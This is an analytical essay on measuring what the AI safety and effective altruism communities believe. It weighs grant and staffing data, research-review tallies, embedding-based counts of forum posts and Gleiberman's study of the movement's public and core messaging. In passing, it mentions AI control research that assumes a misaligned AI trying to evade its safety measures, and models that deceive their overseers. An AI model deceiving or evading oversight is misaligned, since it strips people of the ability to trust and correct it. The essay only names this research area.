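The SFF result is fairly reliable, since even the lowest estimate for AI is 82%, but it doesn't break down the AI money. The 43% for field-building is much less reliable. It includes large government programmes such as the British AI taskforce, which other people might count as research or governance. The dataset is also missing many grants. It has about $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, which is less than Coefficient's database shows for 2025 alone. In the dataset, government money overtakes philanthropy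 around 2023, but this may only be because of the missing grants.

The largest collection is Manifund's *Trace* (2026), which by November covered $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders. An AI model assigned most of its cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. None of these sources reliably shows how the money from 2025 or 2026 was divided among technical research, governance and field-building.

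### When one funder has most of the money

Even if every grant were labelled correctly, it would still be unclear whose priorities the totals reflect. In an invented example, one large funder makes 60 grants worth $90 million. Technical research gets $63 million (30 grants), governance $9 million (10) and field-building $18 million (20). Twenty small funders each give $500,000, split into five equal grants. Fifteen of them support only governance and five support only technical research.

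| Invented example | Technical research | Governance | Field-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dollars | 65.5% | 16.5% | 18% |
| Share of grants | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| Share of funders who give it the most | 29% | 71% | 0% |

Governance ranks last by dollars but first by the other two measures. If the large funder moves $20 million from technical research to governance, governance's share of the dollars more than doubles, to 36.5%, even though the other 20 funders haven't changed their priorities.

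Coefficient gave 72% of the money on Manifund's list of 2025 donations, but it made about 45% of the grants that Manifund could count. The list has figures for eight funders that year, including Coefficient. Coefficient's share of the money could fall to about 54% in 2026 if the other funders give as much as Manifund expects.

But counting funders by name can make the money look more varied than it is. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient's money, also put up $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that SFF recommended in its main round in 2026. In 2025, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* named five principal supporters of the research non-profit. Longterm Wiki records a three-year grant of $28.7 million from Coefficient to FAR.AI that September. If the announced total includes that grant, the other four supporters gave very little between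 them.

The decisions also rest with few people. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient's AI teams, so $1 billion a year works out to about $23 million each. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The spending is therefore evidence of what a few dozen professionals think, in a community with thousands of members.

Dollar totals can also understate the influence of small donors. In August 2023 four people gave $143,000 through Manifund to start Timaeus, a small research group. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received the $160 million. That grant was over 1,100 times as large, but the first four donors had to decide whether to back the group before it had any results.

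### Where people work

Headcounts give less weight to rich funders than grant totals do. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated about 600 and 500. If both estimates are right, the technical workforce doubled in three years while the non-technical workforce grew fivefold.

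McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked on safety. His estimates are rough. Apart Research appears twice in his technical table, once with 10 people and once with 40. A reader who works at a Cambridge institute thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people McAleese listed there worked on the relevant kind of AI governance. McAleese agreed with another reader's objection that he had counted people at AI safety organisations, and so had missed many academics who do the same research without using the label.

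The community isn't responsible for all the growth in governance jobs, either, because governments created some of them. The European AI Office is the largest employer in the non-technical table, with 50 people. Together with the British and American government institutes, it accounts for 85 of the 489 jobs. The people in those jobs may not have read founding texts such as *Superintelligence*.

The count of company staff is the least certain part. McAleese's table lists 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, while Arb Research estimates that over 500 people work on iterative alignment alone. Companies employ about a seventh of the technical field or around half of it, depending on the definition of safety work.

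### Theory and work on current models

Much of the early technical work was theoretical. MIRI's main subject was agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for an agent to have goals, make decisions or change itself without changing what it wants. This work is meant to apply to a superintelligence of any design, so it doesn't depend on how today's models work.

Very few people now work on agent foundations. McAleese's data includes three active organisations in the field, with eight people between them. Adding the Alignment Research Center, which has four people and does other theoretical work, brings the total to 12 out of 620, or 2%.

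Theory makes up a somewhat larger share of publications. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts papers and posts from the year to November 2025 into research agendas, which are groups of projects with similar methods or aims. The totals by heading, excluding the review's separate lists for each company, are as follows.

| Kind of work | Outputs listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
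| Training, steering and monitoring current models | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Everything else | 100 | 13% |

Nearly four fifths of the listed outputs are mainly about current models, but these figures measure effort only loosely. The same paper can appear under several headings, and one evaluation may take a large team as long as a theorist spends on three blog posts. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter from AE Studio found that the titles listed for his company's work didn't belong to any real papers or posts. Coefficient paid for the review, though it is hard to see how that would affect the count.

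AI control, a popular agenda with 22 outputs, starts by assuming that an AI is misaligned and actively trying to get around its safety measures. Researchers then test whether people could still get useful work out of it. They experiment on current models, but they are preparing for something very like Bostrom's treacherous turn. The 8% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of researchers who believe the founding arguments.

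The reviewers also guessed which of 13 classic alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. On the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) website, 26 of roughly 75 agendas address the problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and 29 address goals that stop working as intended in new situations. Only eight address instrumental convergence. Perhaps researchers doubt the idea, or accept it but see no direct way to work on it.

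Iterative alignment fits the founding arguments much less well. According to Arb Research, the case for it assumes that alignment is easier to achieve than dangerous capabilities and that deceiving people is hard for a model without practice. Yudkowsky would reject both assumptions. But Arb's reviewers reconstructed this case themselves, and the people doing the work might say only that it is useful and that a company pays them to do it.

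MIRI is the clearest example of why jobs are an unreliable guide to beliefs. In 2024 it moved from technical research to communications and policy, which McAleese's tables show as ten technical jobs lost and five advocacy jobs gained. A year later Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's best-known figures, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so anyone who treated theoretical research as a sign of belief in the founding arguments would have wrongly concluded that MIRI was losing faith in them.

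### Whether people work on what they think matters

Researchers need salaries, and many also need publications, so they may choose projects that someone will fund or publish. Arb Research's reviewers admit they mostly found "legible work on legible problems", the kind one can already write a paper about. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* argues that agent foundations faded partly because abstract theory stopped convincing donors once large language models became dominant. If that is right, some people who now study language models may still consider theory more important.

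AE Studio's survey suggests the opposite, since alignment researchers favoured theory least even though their answers didn't affect their salaries. But only people with a current grant could take part, so the survey excluded people who couldn't get funding for the work they preferred.

The small Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on how to make an AI accept correction or let people switch it off, a problem that goes back to the early theorists. Its first round drew over 100 applicants, and it gave eight of them a total of $132,000. Some applicants had presumably adapted their interests to the funding, but far more people were willing to work on this one problem than you would expect from McAleese's figure of 12 theorists.

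Priorities and spending differ elsewhere too. Guests at the 2026 summit wanted more resources for advocacy and governance. AE Studio noticed that effective altruism's funding was closer to the views members attributed to others than to members' own views.

Data on rejected applications would help explain such gaps. Suppose a funder receives 100 technical proposals and 20 on governance, and accepts 40% of each. Technical research gets 40 of the 48 grants, or 83%, entirely because there were more technical proposals. If the funder instead accepted 10% of the technical proposals and 80% of the governance ones, it would make 10 technical grants and 16 governance grants. That would suggest that the funder preferred governance or that the governance proposals were much better. To tell which, one would also need the scores reviewers gave before they knew the budget, and their reasons for each rejection.

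At least one organisation, grantmaking.ai, has roughly this kind of data. In 2026 the project, which is housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for a $1 million round. Its reviewers endorsed 91 and it funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects were not funded. If someone sorted all 581 applications by subject, they could compare what applicants wanted to do, what reviewers thought worthwhile and what was funded.

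Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, could provide even better evidence about core figures. According to *Lightcone Commons*, every funder and evaluator submits a "funding order", a ranked list of what they would ideally fund. The evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares and Scott Alexander. Their rankings would show where each of them thinks the next dollar should go, including to projects that received no funding. But evaluators earn 2% of the money funders direct through their lists, which gives them a reason to rank projects that funders already like.

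Sudden changes in funding probably reveal the most about researchers' priorities. The FTX Future Fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, and then collapsed with its parent company that November. Someone could check what the people it had paid were working on a year later. Those who kept working on the same problem for less money presumably thought it mattered, but those who switched may have either changed their minds or just needed the income.

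## What counting topics in forum posts can show

Unlike grants and jobs, forum posts don't need a funder, so they may show interests that no funder supports. There are too many posts for one person to read, so researchers have used software to count how often each subject comes up. These counts measure how much people write about a subject, not what they believe about it.

### From text to numbers

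The researcher first chooses a corpus, the collection of texts to analyse. It could be every post on a forum, or only the posts with a certain topic label.

A language model then turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents what the text is about. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no simple meanings, but an invented example with two numbers shows how the comparison works. Suppose the first number is higher the more a text discusses superintelligence, and the second is higher the more it discusses malware.

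| Invented post | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A: Why a superintelligence would seek power | (0.9, 0.1) |
| B: Why a superintelligence would not seek power | (0.8, 0.2) |
| C: How criminals use chatbots to write malware | (0.1, 0.9) |

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Multiply the matching numbers, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of the two lists (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares). For A and B this gives

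(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.906 × 0.825) = 0.99,

while A and C get only 0.22. The software places A and B almost on top of each other, although they reach opposite conclusions.

The researcher can then use the embeddings for clustering, which groups similar texts without preset categories, or for classification, which sorts texts into categories the researcher has defined. Finally, people label a sample of the texts and compare their labels with the software's.

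### Five clusters of alignment research

In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues used clustering to map the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints in their collection. Given their age, the results are now mainly of historical interest. They embedded only each text's title and abstract, or the first few paragraphs if a post had no abstract.

Kirchner and colleagues grouped the texts with k-means, a clustering method in which the researcher chooses the number of clusters. The software places that many centres among the embeddings, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The team chose five clusters and named them afterwards, based on who had written the texts and which words were common.

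| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Share | Most that five authors could have written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and theory | 988 | 31% | 45% |
| Value alignment | What people want, and how to make AI respect it | 670 | 21% | 25% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% | 13% |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 18% | 29% |
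| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | 12% | 18% |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of posts and preprints intended for analysis, so the shares are approximate. The last column gives upper limits because an article with two authors may count once for each.

Foundations was the oldest cluster, and its share of each year's articles fell as the other kinds of work grew. Kirchner and colleagues counted fewer than 20 articles in the field in 2017 and over 400 a year by 2022, so theorists could have written more every year even as their share fell, and the decline doesn't show that they were losing interest.

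The foundations cluster also depended heavily on a few people. Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote 154 of its 988 articles. If he had stopped posting, the cluster would have shrunk by up to a sixth, even if nobody else had changed subject.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing five clusters was partly a matter of judgement, so a claim that alignment research "has five main areas" partly reflects that choice. Adding clusters always brings the texts closer to their cluster centres, so this distance alone can't determine the best number. Researchers look for the point after which adding clusters helps much less, but people can disagree about where that is. Matt Brooks, who analysed EA Forum posts from 2024 and 2025, tried 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 clusters.

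The 31% for foundations comes from k-means, which groups texts with similar wording. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which puts theory at 8%, sorts work by its aims and methods instead. The two categories may contain quite different work, so the gap between the figures doesn't establish that theory declined sharply in three years.

Kirchner and colleagues' first count also showed a false trend, a sharp drop in alignment preprints after 2019. The drop appeared because they had started from reading lists mostly compiled in 2020 or earlier. They then trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on thousands of other AI preprints. The classifier was fairly rough. Given one alignment paper and one other paper that alignment researchers had cited, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. It was still good enough to find the missing papers, and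 alignment preprints then appeared to be growing as fast as forum posts.

### Paperclips and bombs on LessWrong

The most detailed study of how AI risk discussion changed on LessWrong is *From Paperclips to Bombs*, which David Harket posted on the site. His team collected posts under the site's "ai-risk" and "alignment" tags from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT. After cleaning the data, they had 884 posts.

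The team began by reading posts and comments that software had sorted into 108 topics, each with a list of typical words. One list included "llms" (large language models) and "actor", so the team expected the topic to be language models that act on their own, but "actor" mostly came from "bad actor", a person who misuses AI. Another list included "think", which suggested a debate about machines that can think, but the word was there because users kept writing "I think".

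From this reading the team defined two categories:

- **Abstract risk:** disasters that future AI systems cause through their own goals, usually argued in a philosophical style. The standard example is an AI that turns the world into paperclips because somebody told it to make paperclips.
- **Tangible risk:** harm that people could do with current systems, such as writing malware or building bombs, usually argued from experiments.

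They then wrote 32 example sentences for each category and used embeddings to compare every post with all of them. A post's score for a category was 70% its similarity to the closest example and 30% its average similarity to all 32. They assigned each post to the category where it scored higher.

The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. Many posts mixed the two kinds of risk, so the team also measured how far each post leaned towards one kind, and left out posts with low scores. By this measure, the average post became more tangible after ChatGPT (effect size 0.41) and after GPT-4 came out in March 2023 (effect size 0.29).

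The effect size here is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the leanings follow a bell curve, 0.41 means that a random post from after ChatGPT's release had about a 61% chance of leaning more tangible than a random earlier one, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. Harket's team calls this a medium-to-large effect, but by the usual convention (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) it falls between small and medium.

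The two effects may also be one effect counted twice, because every post written after GPT-4's release was also written after ChatGPT's. If the comparison group for GPT-4 included posts from before ChatGPT, a single shift in late 2022 would have produced both results.

Both kinds of writing can also grow while one loses share. The study's test statistic fits a corpus of roughly 280 LessWrong posts from the first year and 600 from the second. If so, posts about the newer, tangible worries tripled from about 80 to 240, and posts about the older, abstract ones also rose, from about 200 to 365.

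### How errors change the numbers

To check the classifier, three members of the team each labelled the same 40 posts, then agreed on a final label for each. The classifier matched the final label on 34 posts, or 85%.

With so few posts, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 71% to 93%. An accuracy of 71% would be poor, since labeling every post in the corpus "abstract" would probably be correct about 70% of the time.

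The team points out that the classifier's 85% is better than the 80% agreement between pairs of human readers, but the first figure measures agreement with the final answers and the second measures agreement between individual readers. If three readers choose between two labels and pairs of them agree 80% of the time, they are unanimous on about 70% of posts and split two to one on the rest. The average reader then agrees with the majority 90% of the time. If the final answers mostly followed the majority, the readers did slightly better than the classifier.

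Errors also distort the shares themselves. Suppose the classifier misfiles a fraction *e* of the posts in each category, and the true share of tangible posts is *t*. The share it reports is

*t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*.

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (reported share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

| Share of each category misfiled | True tangible share before ChatGPT | True share after | Rise in percentage points |
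|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.5% | 39.5% | 11 |
| 7% | 25% | 38% | 13 |
| 15% | 19% | 35% | 16 |
| 25% | 7% | 29% | 22 |

If the classifier made errors at the same rates in both years, the true rise was larger than the reported one, because putting posts in the wrong category makes any difference between the years look smaller.

The errors may have changed over time, though, because the vocabulary did. At least one of the example sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT. A post written after ChatGPT's release might open by mentioning it and go on to argue that a superintelligence will kill everyone. That opening would make the post more likely to be classified as "tangible" than the same argument written before the release.

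A modest rise in the rate at which the classifier misfiled abstract posts as tangible could produce the whole result. Suppose 19% of posts were tangible in both years, and the classifier always caught 85% of them. If the share of abstract posts it misfiled rose from 15% to 29%, the reported share of tangible posts would rise from about 28% to about 40%, even though people's topics hadn't changed. A test on 40 posts is too small to rule this out.

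At least some of the rise is probably real, because ChatGPT gave people a real system to experiment on and many of them did. But we can't tell from the study whether the true rise was five points or twenty. Labelling about 200 posts from each year by hand would measure each year's accuracy to within about five points, and deleting product names before the comparison would remove the most obvious source of bias.

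Leaving out low-scoring posts helps less than it seems to, because the team's "confidence" score is the winning category's score, not its lead over the other category. For example, a hypothetical post might have a similarity of 0.50 to its closest tangible example and an average similarity of 0.20 to the tangible examples. Its tangible score would be 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.41. If the matching figures for abstract risk were 0.45 and 0.30, its abstract score would be 0.405. The post would be almost a tie, but it would pass the team's cut-off of 0.35 and count as a confident case of tangible risk. In support of the score, the team notes that half of the misfiled posts, three of six, had low confidence.

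The design is also somewhat circular. The team based its two categories on two topics it had picked partly because activity in them seemed to shift around the two releases, so it was fairly likely to find a shift.

### Whether LessWrong has two camps

Harket's team also asked whether the two kinds of risk attract different writers. At low confidence thresholds, 94% of authors had written posts in both categories, and the team concluded that LessWrong has one shared discussion rather than two camps. But the overlap fell to 2.3% as the threshold rose.

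Neither number supports much of a conclusion. At most 349 of the 884 posts (39.5%) were tangible, so if each post has one author, at most 349 people wrote a tangible one. The corpus had around 450 authors, so the overlap among all of them was at most about 80%. The 94% presumably refers to a narrower group, such as authors with several posts.

The fall to 2.3% is largely what one would expect from discarding posts. If every author wrote one abstract and one tangible post, and a strict threshold kept a random 10% of posts, each author would have a 19% chance of having at least one post left and a 1% chance of having both. The overlap among the remaining authors would be 1/19, or about 5%, even though every author wrote about both subjects.

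A better test would measure how one-sided each author's posts are, using only authors with at least, say, six posts. Shuffling the category labels at random among all the posts would show how one-sided authors would look by chance. If they were actually much more one-sided than that, they would be specialising. But specialising wouldn't make them a camp, since someone who writes only about malware may agree with everything in *Superintelligence*.

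### What gets into a corpus

Tags are a convenient way to collect posts, but a tag's associations can affect which posts users apply it to. LessWrong's *AI Risk* tag page lists the orthogonality thesis and the paperclip maximiser as related subjects, and the posts near the top include "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's "What failure looks like". A user with a new post on cyberattacks might reasonably decide it belongs elsewhere. Harket's corpus may therefore have leaned towards the founding texts from the start. If users later applied the tag more loosely, the corpus would seem to show that their interests had changed.

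The ranking of subjects also depends on what is counted. In 2023, AI safety became the most common tag on EA Forum posts, but it ranked third by number of comments or total karma, behind the effective altruism community and how to build it. Most posts carry several tags, so several subjects can gain share at once, as animal welfare and global health both did that year.

Counts of forum posts miss writing that is published only elsewhere. *EA Forum's interest in cause areas over time*, an earlier count of tags, found many more posts about subjects such as community building and rationality than about any particular cause. Its author thought this might be because organisations publish their research on malaria or AI on their own websites, whereas the forum is the obvious place for posts about the community.

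A forum's front page is an even narrower sample. In *Is EA half AI*, a newcomer to the EA Forum counted at least six threads about AI among the 11 on the front page. Someone replied that AI risk and global health were about tied as effective altruists' top priority in a 2024 survey. Both can be correct, because the front page favours recent posts and there is news about AI every week, unlike global health work such as distributing bed nets.

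A few prolific writers can have a large effect on word counts. Brooks built a tool that tracks how often EA Forum users mention a word, and found that "nematode" was a more popular keyword than "existential risk" in July 2025. (Nematodes are tiny worms, and some effective altruists worry that those living in soil may suffer in vast numbers.) A small group that writes a great deal about an unusual subject can produce such a result, so it doesn't show that the movement cares more about worms than about human extinction. One user posted 1,134 comments in the period Brooks studied.

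Counting each author once per subject or reporting the number of authors next to the number of posts would reduce this problem. Neither method would capture the views of people who read the forums but never post.

### Attention and agreement

Even a perfect count of topics would not show what the writers believe. Software that counts topics would record Adamczewski's critical essay on Bostrom's idea of a sudden jump the same way as a post by Yudkowsky defending that idea.

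Harket's categories also make some posts hard to classify, because they combine the source of the danger (AI or people) with its timing and the style of argument. A post reporting an experiment in which a current model deceived its overseers is about an AI with bad goals, but it has the empirical style of the tangible posts. If such posts ended up under "tangible", some of the apparent move away from the founding arguments would be people testing those arguments. A post about a future general who uses obedient AI to seize a country fits neither category well.

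Researchers can now use language models to record what an author thinks about a claim as well as whether the claim comes up. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) did this in *Why They Disagree* for interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. They used several language models together to extract each speaker's conclusions and the premises behind them, and to label each premise as a definition, fact, forecast, causal claim or value judgement.

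The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Koçak and colleagues recorded the attitude of each one and found 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. A topic count would have given only the total, without showing that about two fifths of the conclusions suggested things would probably be fine.

They could also compare the reasoning of people who had never debated each other. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the danger, argued that everyone's personal AI assistant would block manipulation by other AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from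 a failure. This comparison provides close to the information one would want about the founding arguments, without a questionnaire.

People often leave premises unstated, and the language models had to supply at least one for 76% of the conclusions. On a forum, they could easily supply the wrong one. If someone writes only that AI companies should slow down, a model trained on a lot of LessWrong posts might add a fear of misaligned takeover when the author was thinking about jobs. Koçak and colleagues had two people check the results for 30 speakers. The researchers also note that what someone argues in public may differ from the reasoning that convinced that person.

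Forum threads are messier than interviews. In *Disentangling Threads*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on a Reddit discussion of American schools with about 320 comments. Language models found 89% of the topics that human readers had found. They were better than older classifiers, but worse than people, at labelling which comments expressed agreement or disagreement. The test covered only one thread, on a subject with much less jargon than alignment. Sarcasm can also cause errors. When GPT-5 looked for points on which users of Bluesky and Truth Social agreed about AI, some of the posts it cited were sarcastic and meant the opposite.

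Researchers also choose a model and a prompt, and different choices can give different answers. Someone who tries ten combinations and reports the most interesting result may mislead readers unintentionally. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) is about the risks of using language models to label text, including the topic and stance of tweets. A sensible precaution is to choose the model and prompt in advance, then also publish results from several others.

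Recent projects have mostly used language models to rate the community's writing, and these ratings don't show what the authors believe. Alejandro Botas, who worked with Brooks, had models grade a quarter of the EA Forum's posts since 2024 for qualities such as reasoning and use of evidence, and so far has checked the grades only against karma. *Most impactful posts on Effective Altruism Forum* uses a Claude model to score posts by how much good their ideas might do.

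The largest of these projects, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026), is a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its creator started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude summarise and tag those it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The creator warns that the database leans towards the starting papers and covers blog posts poorly, and has been working on adding LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

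Nobody seems to have published a count of how many posts on these forums accept or reject each founding claim. Such a count would now be manageable. For each of the six claims, a model could label a post as asserting it, rejecting it, discussing it without taking a side, or not mentioning it, and people could check a few hundred labels from each year. Invented figures for instrumental convergence show why this would be worth doing.

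| Invented example | Posts that discuss it | Assert it | Reject it | Take no side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50 | 35 | 5 | 10 |
| 2026 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Among the posts that take a side, support for the idea has fallen from 88% to 50%. A topic count would show only that attention had doubled, which could be mistaken for growing support.

People tend to stop arguing about claims they all accept, so they may post about a claim less often because more of them accept it. A LessWrong user who accepted instrumental convergence fifteen years ago may have as little reason to post about it as a biologist has to post that evolution is true.

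## Inferring members' beliefs from leading texts

Many critics and historians of AI safety describe the community by closely reading its best-known authors, without counting anything. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, attributes to the community "utopian-apocalyptic fantasies" and deep ties to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. In support, it cites work that links the movement's "prominent thinkers and organizations" to a family of older ideologies.

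Getting from prominent thinkers to a whole community takes three premises:

1. The leading texts express what their authors believe.
2. Those authors steer the community's institutions, by running organisations, giving out money or setting reading lists.
3. Members accept the authors' aims, or at least serve them.

The last premise claims both that members share the authors' aims and that they serve them. People serve an aim if their work advances it, even if they don't share it. If members only serve the authors' aims, a critic can still say a lot about what the community does, but not about what it believes.

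*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and says that effective altruism has heavily influenced the field. These claims could be true even if most safety researchers today found Bostrom and Yudkowsky unconvincing.

### Two versions of effective altruism

The most thorough study of this kind is Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023). Gleiberman, then a PhD student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, studied effective altruism, not AI safety as such.

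She watched the movement online for four years without joining in or creating any accounts, and saved over 12,000 documents. The paper draws on 4,836 of them, mostly written between 2006 and 2022. Of these, 1,197 came from three forums: 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia, a utilitarian forum defunct since 2014. Other material came from more than 200 organisations and the personal sites of about 90 influential people. It included handbooks, syllabuses, tax forms and recordings of meetings. She also used archived web pages to see how organisations had reworded their missions, and traced money from funders to recipients.

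She concluded that effective altruism had two messages from the start, one for the public about poverty and one for its core about AI and existential risk. Both used the same vocabulary. To the public, "impartiality" meant that a child in a distant country matters as much as a child next door, while to the core it meant that people born a million years from now matter as much as people alive today. "Evidence and reason" meant randomised trials to the public and expected-value calculations to the core. Because the words stayed the same, a newcomer could move gradually from bed nets to superintelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism itself described recruitment as a funnel, with a wide "audience" at the top and a narrow "core" at the bottom.

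Her strongest evidence is what influential members wrote when they discussed how to present the movement:

- In 2011, a high-school student remarked that the careers group soon to be called 80,000 Hours only ever talked about saving lives. A leader of Giving What We Can, a group that asked people to pledge a tenth of their income, replied under the name "utilitymonster" that this was exactly right. The group should talk that way in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk".
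- In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it brought visibility and, eventually, more people to "the actual plot", meaning existential risk.
- In 2015, Scott Alexander, who supported AI risk charities, agreed that supporters should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".
- In 2018, Jonas Vollmer said that his fundraising organisation prioritised the long-term future, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

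Gleiberman shows that several of the founders, at least, were interested in existential risk all along, and the dates also support this. Toby Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007, when he came up with the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped create its first logo. Nick Beckstead co-founded its first American chapter in 2010 and told reporters about global poverty while his academic work turned to existential risk. This history is hard to reconcile with the popular story that the movement spent years on malaria and then came to AI by chance.

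Spending is weaker evidence of beliefs. Open Philanthropy gave $22.8 million to buy and renovate Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a venue for events. Gleiberman sees such spending as a sign that the core's donations go to effective altruists themselves. Perhaps they do, but a movement devoted to fighting malaria could also overpay for a conference centre.

### Whose posts she read

Gleiberman decided against interviews because she expected rehearsed answers. The Centre for Effective Altruism advised members to consult it before talking to journalists or researchers, and offered them coaching. She thought people were more candid on their own forums.

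This is a good reason in a study of public relations. Someone who recommended keeping quiet about AI in 2015 might not repeat that advice to an interviewer. But people on a public forum also have an audience, and Gleiberman acknowledges that members perform there as well as discuss. Her choice also left out everyone who reads without posting. An anonymous questionnaire could have reached some of them, and ordinary donors have no obvious need for coaching on how to say which charity they prefer.

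On the forums, Gleiberman prioritized posts by leaders and core members, posts that moderators had promoted, and posts about outreach or the movement's central ideas. She also read each week's most upvoted posts and some unpopular ones. This selection is a sensible way to study the leadership's views, but it is poor evidence of what most members think.

An invented example shows how far off it could be. Suppose a forum has 1,000 writers, and 50 of them are leaders. AI is the top priority for 90% of the leaders and 40% of the others, so it is the top priority for 425 writers, or 42.5%. If leaders wrote 70% of the posts a researcher collects, and each post reflects its author's priorities, the share of posts that favour AI will be

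0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%.

The error is 32.5 percentage points, which is the leaders' excess share of the collection (70% − 5%) times the gap between leaders and others (90% − 40%). Gleiberman doesn't calculate any such percentage, so she doesn't make this mistake. Her readers easily could, because after several dozen quotations from prominent people they may feel that they know what effective altruists think.

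She also warns against inferring members' beliefs from these texts. She writes that not every member holds the views she describes, and she uses a separate name, "grassroots effective altruists", for people who give to poverty charities and think that is the movement's purpose. If the public and the core heard different messages, the core's texts are a poor guide to what everyone else believes. In the 2011 exchange, the leader who wanted to reserve existential risk for hardcore members guessed that 10–15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was heavily interested in it.

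The EA Survey's split between more and less engaged members fits her account only partly, since even highly engaged respondents in 2024 would, on average, give longtermist causes only 39% of the movement's resources.

Gleiberman's definition of a member avoids part of this problem. She reserves "EAs" for people whose work or identity is closely tied to the movement, and places grassroots supporters on the border between insiders and outsiders. In a note, she says effective altruism is essentially what its founders and the leaders of its main organisations say it is. That definition makes her conclusion almost certain to be right, and no survey of donors could count against it, so it is best read as a well-supported claim about leaders.

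Her findings also cast doubt on the premise that leading texts express their authors' views. In 2015, the movement's two leading books were MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and the philosopher Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*, and both were mostly about helping the poor and animals. Anyone who inferred the movement's beliefs from them would have concluded that these were its main concerns. Gleiberman would say, with some justification, that such a reader chose the wrong texts. But choosing the right ones requires knowing which texts are sincere before using them to infer what people believe.

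### A strategy or a vague idea

Members have replied that the ambiguity lies in the idea of doing good itself. People who are hiding nothing can follow the principle "Do the most good you can with limited resources" to different causes, depending on what else they believe. Someone who thinks nobody can predictably affect the distant future may fund malaria nets, while someone who thinks we can affect it, and that it matters most, may end up in AI safety.

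This explains why the two camps share a vocabulary, but not why utilitymonster recommended talking about a different cause from the one they knew the hardcore members were drawn to.

Some influential people favoured concealment, but many of Gleiberman's quotations come from people who disliked it. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, doubted that malaria nets should be the movement's public face. The blogger Ozy Brennan told effective altruists to stop being clever and name the cause they thought best. A 2019 guide for local groups took a middle position. It said that poverty and animal welfare were probably easier to talk about, but advised members to mention a wide range of causes so that nobody would feel they had fallen for a "bait and switch".

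Newcomers also differed in their reactions. Jan Kulveit joined in 2016 and was happy to find that the core cared about the far future, but he still thought the set-up was "somewhat resembling a conspiracy or a church". A forum user called Jeremy took several years to accept longtermism but said he "never felt duped".

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, turned the finding into a stronger accusation. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she writes that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and recruits. Her article relies largely on Gleiberman's quotations, which don't establish such a plan. Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, wasn't a founder. MacAskill was, and in 2012 he wrote that existential risk dwarfs poverty as a problem, but he wrote this publicly on LessWrong and added that saving a life in a poor country was still a good thing to do. Utilitymonster's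 forum advice is the closest to evidence of a plan, but Gleiberman withholds this leader's identity, and advice from one leader doesn't show what the founders planned.

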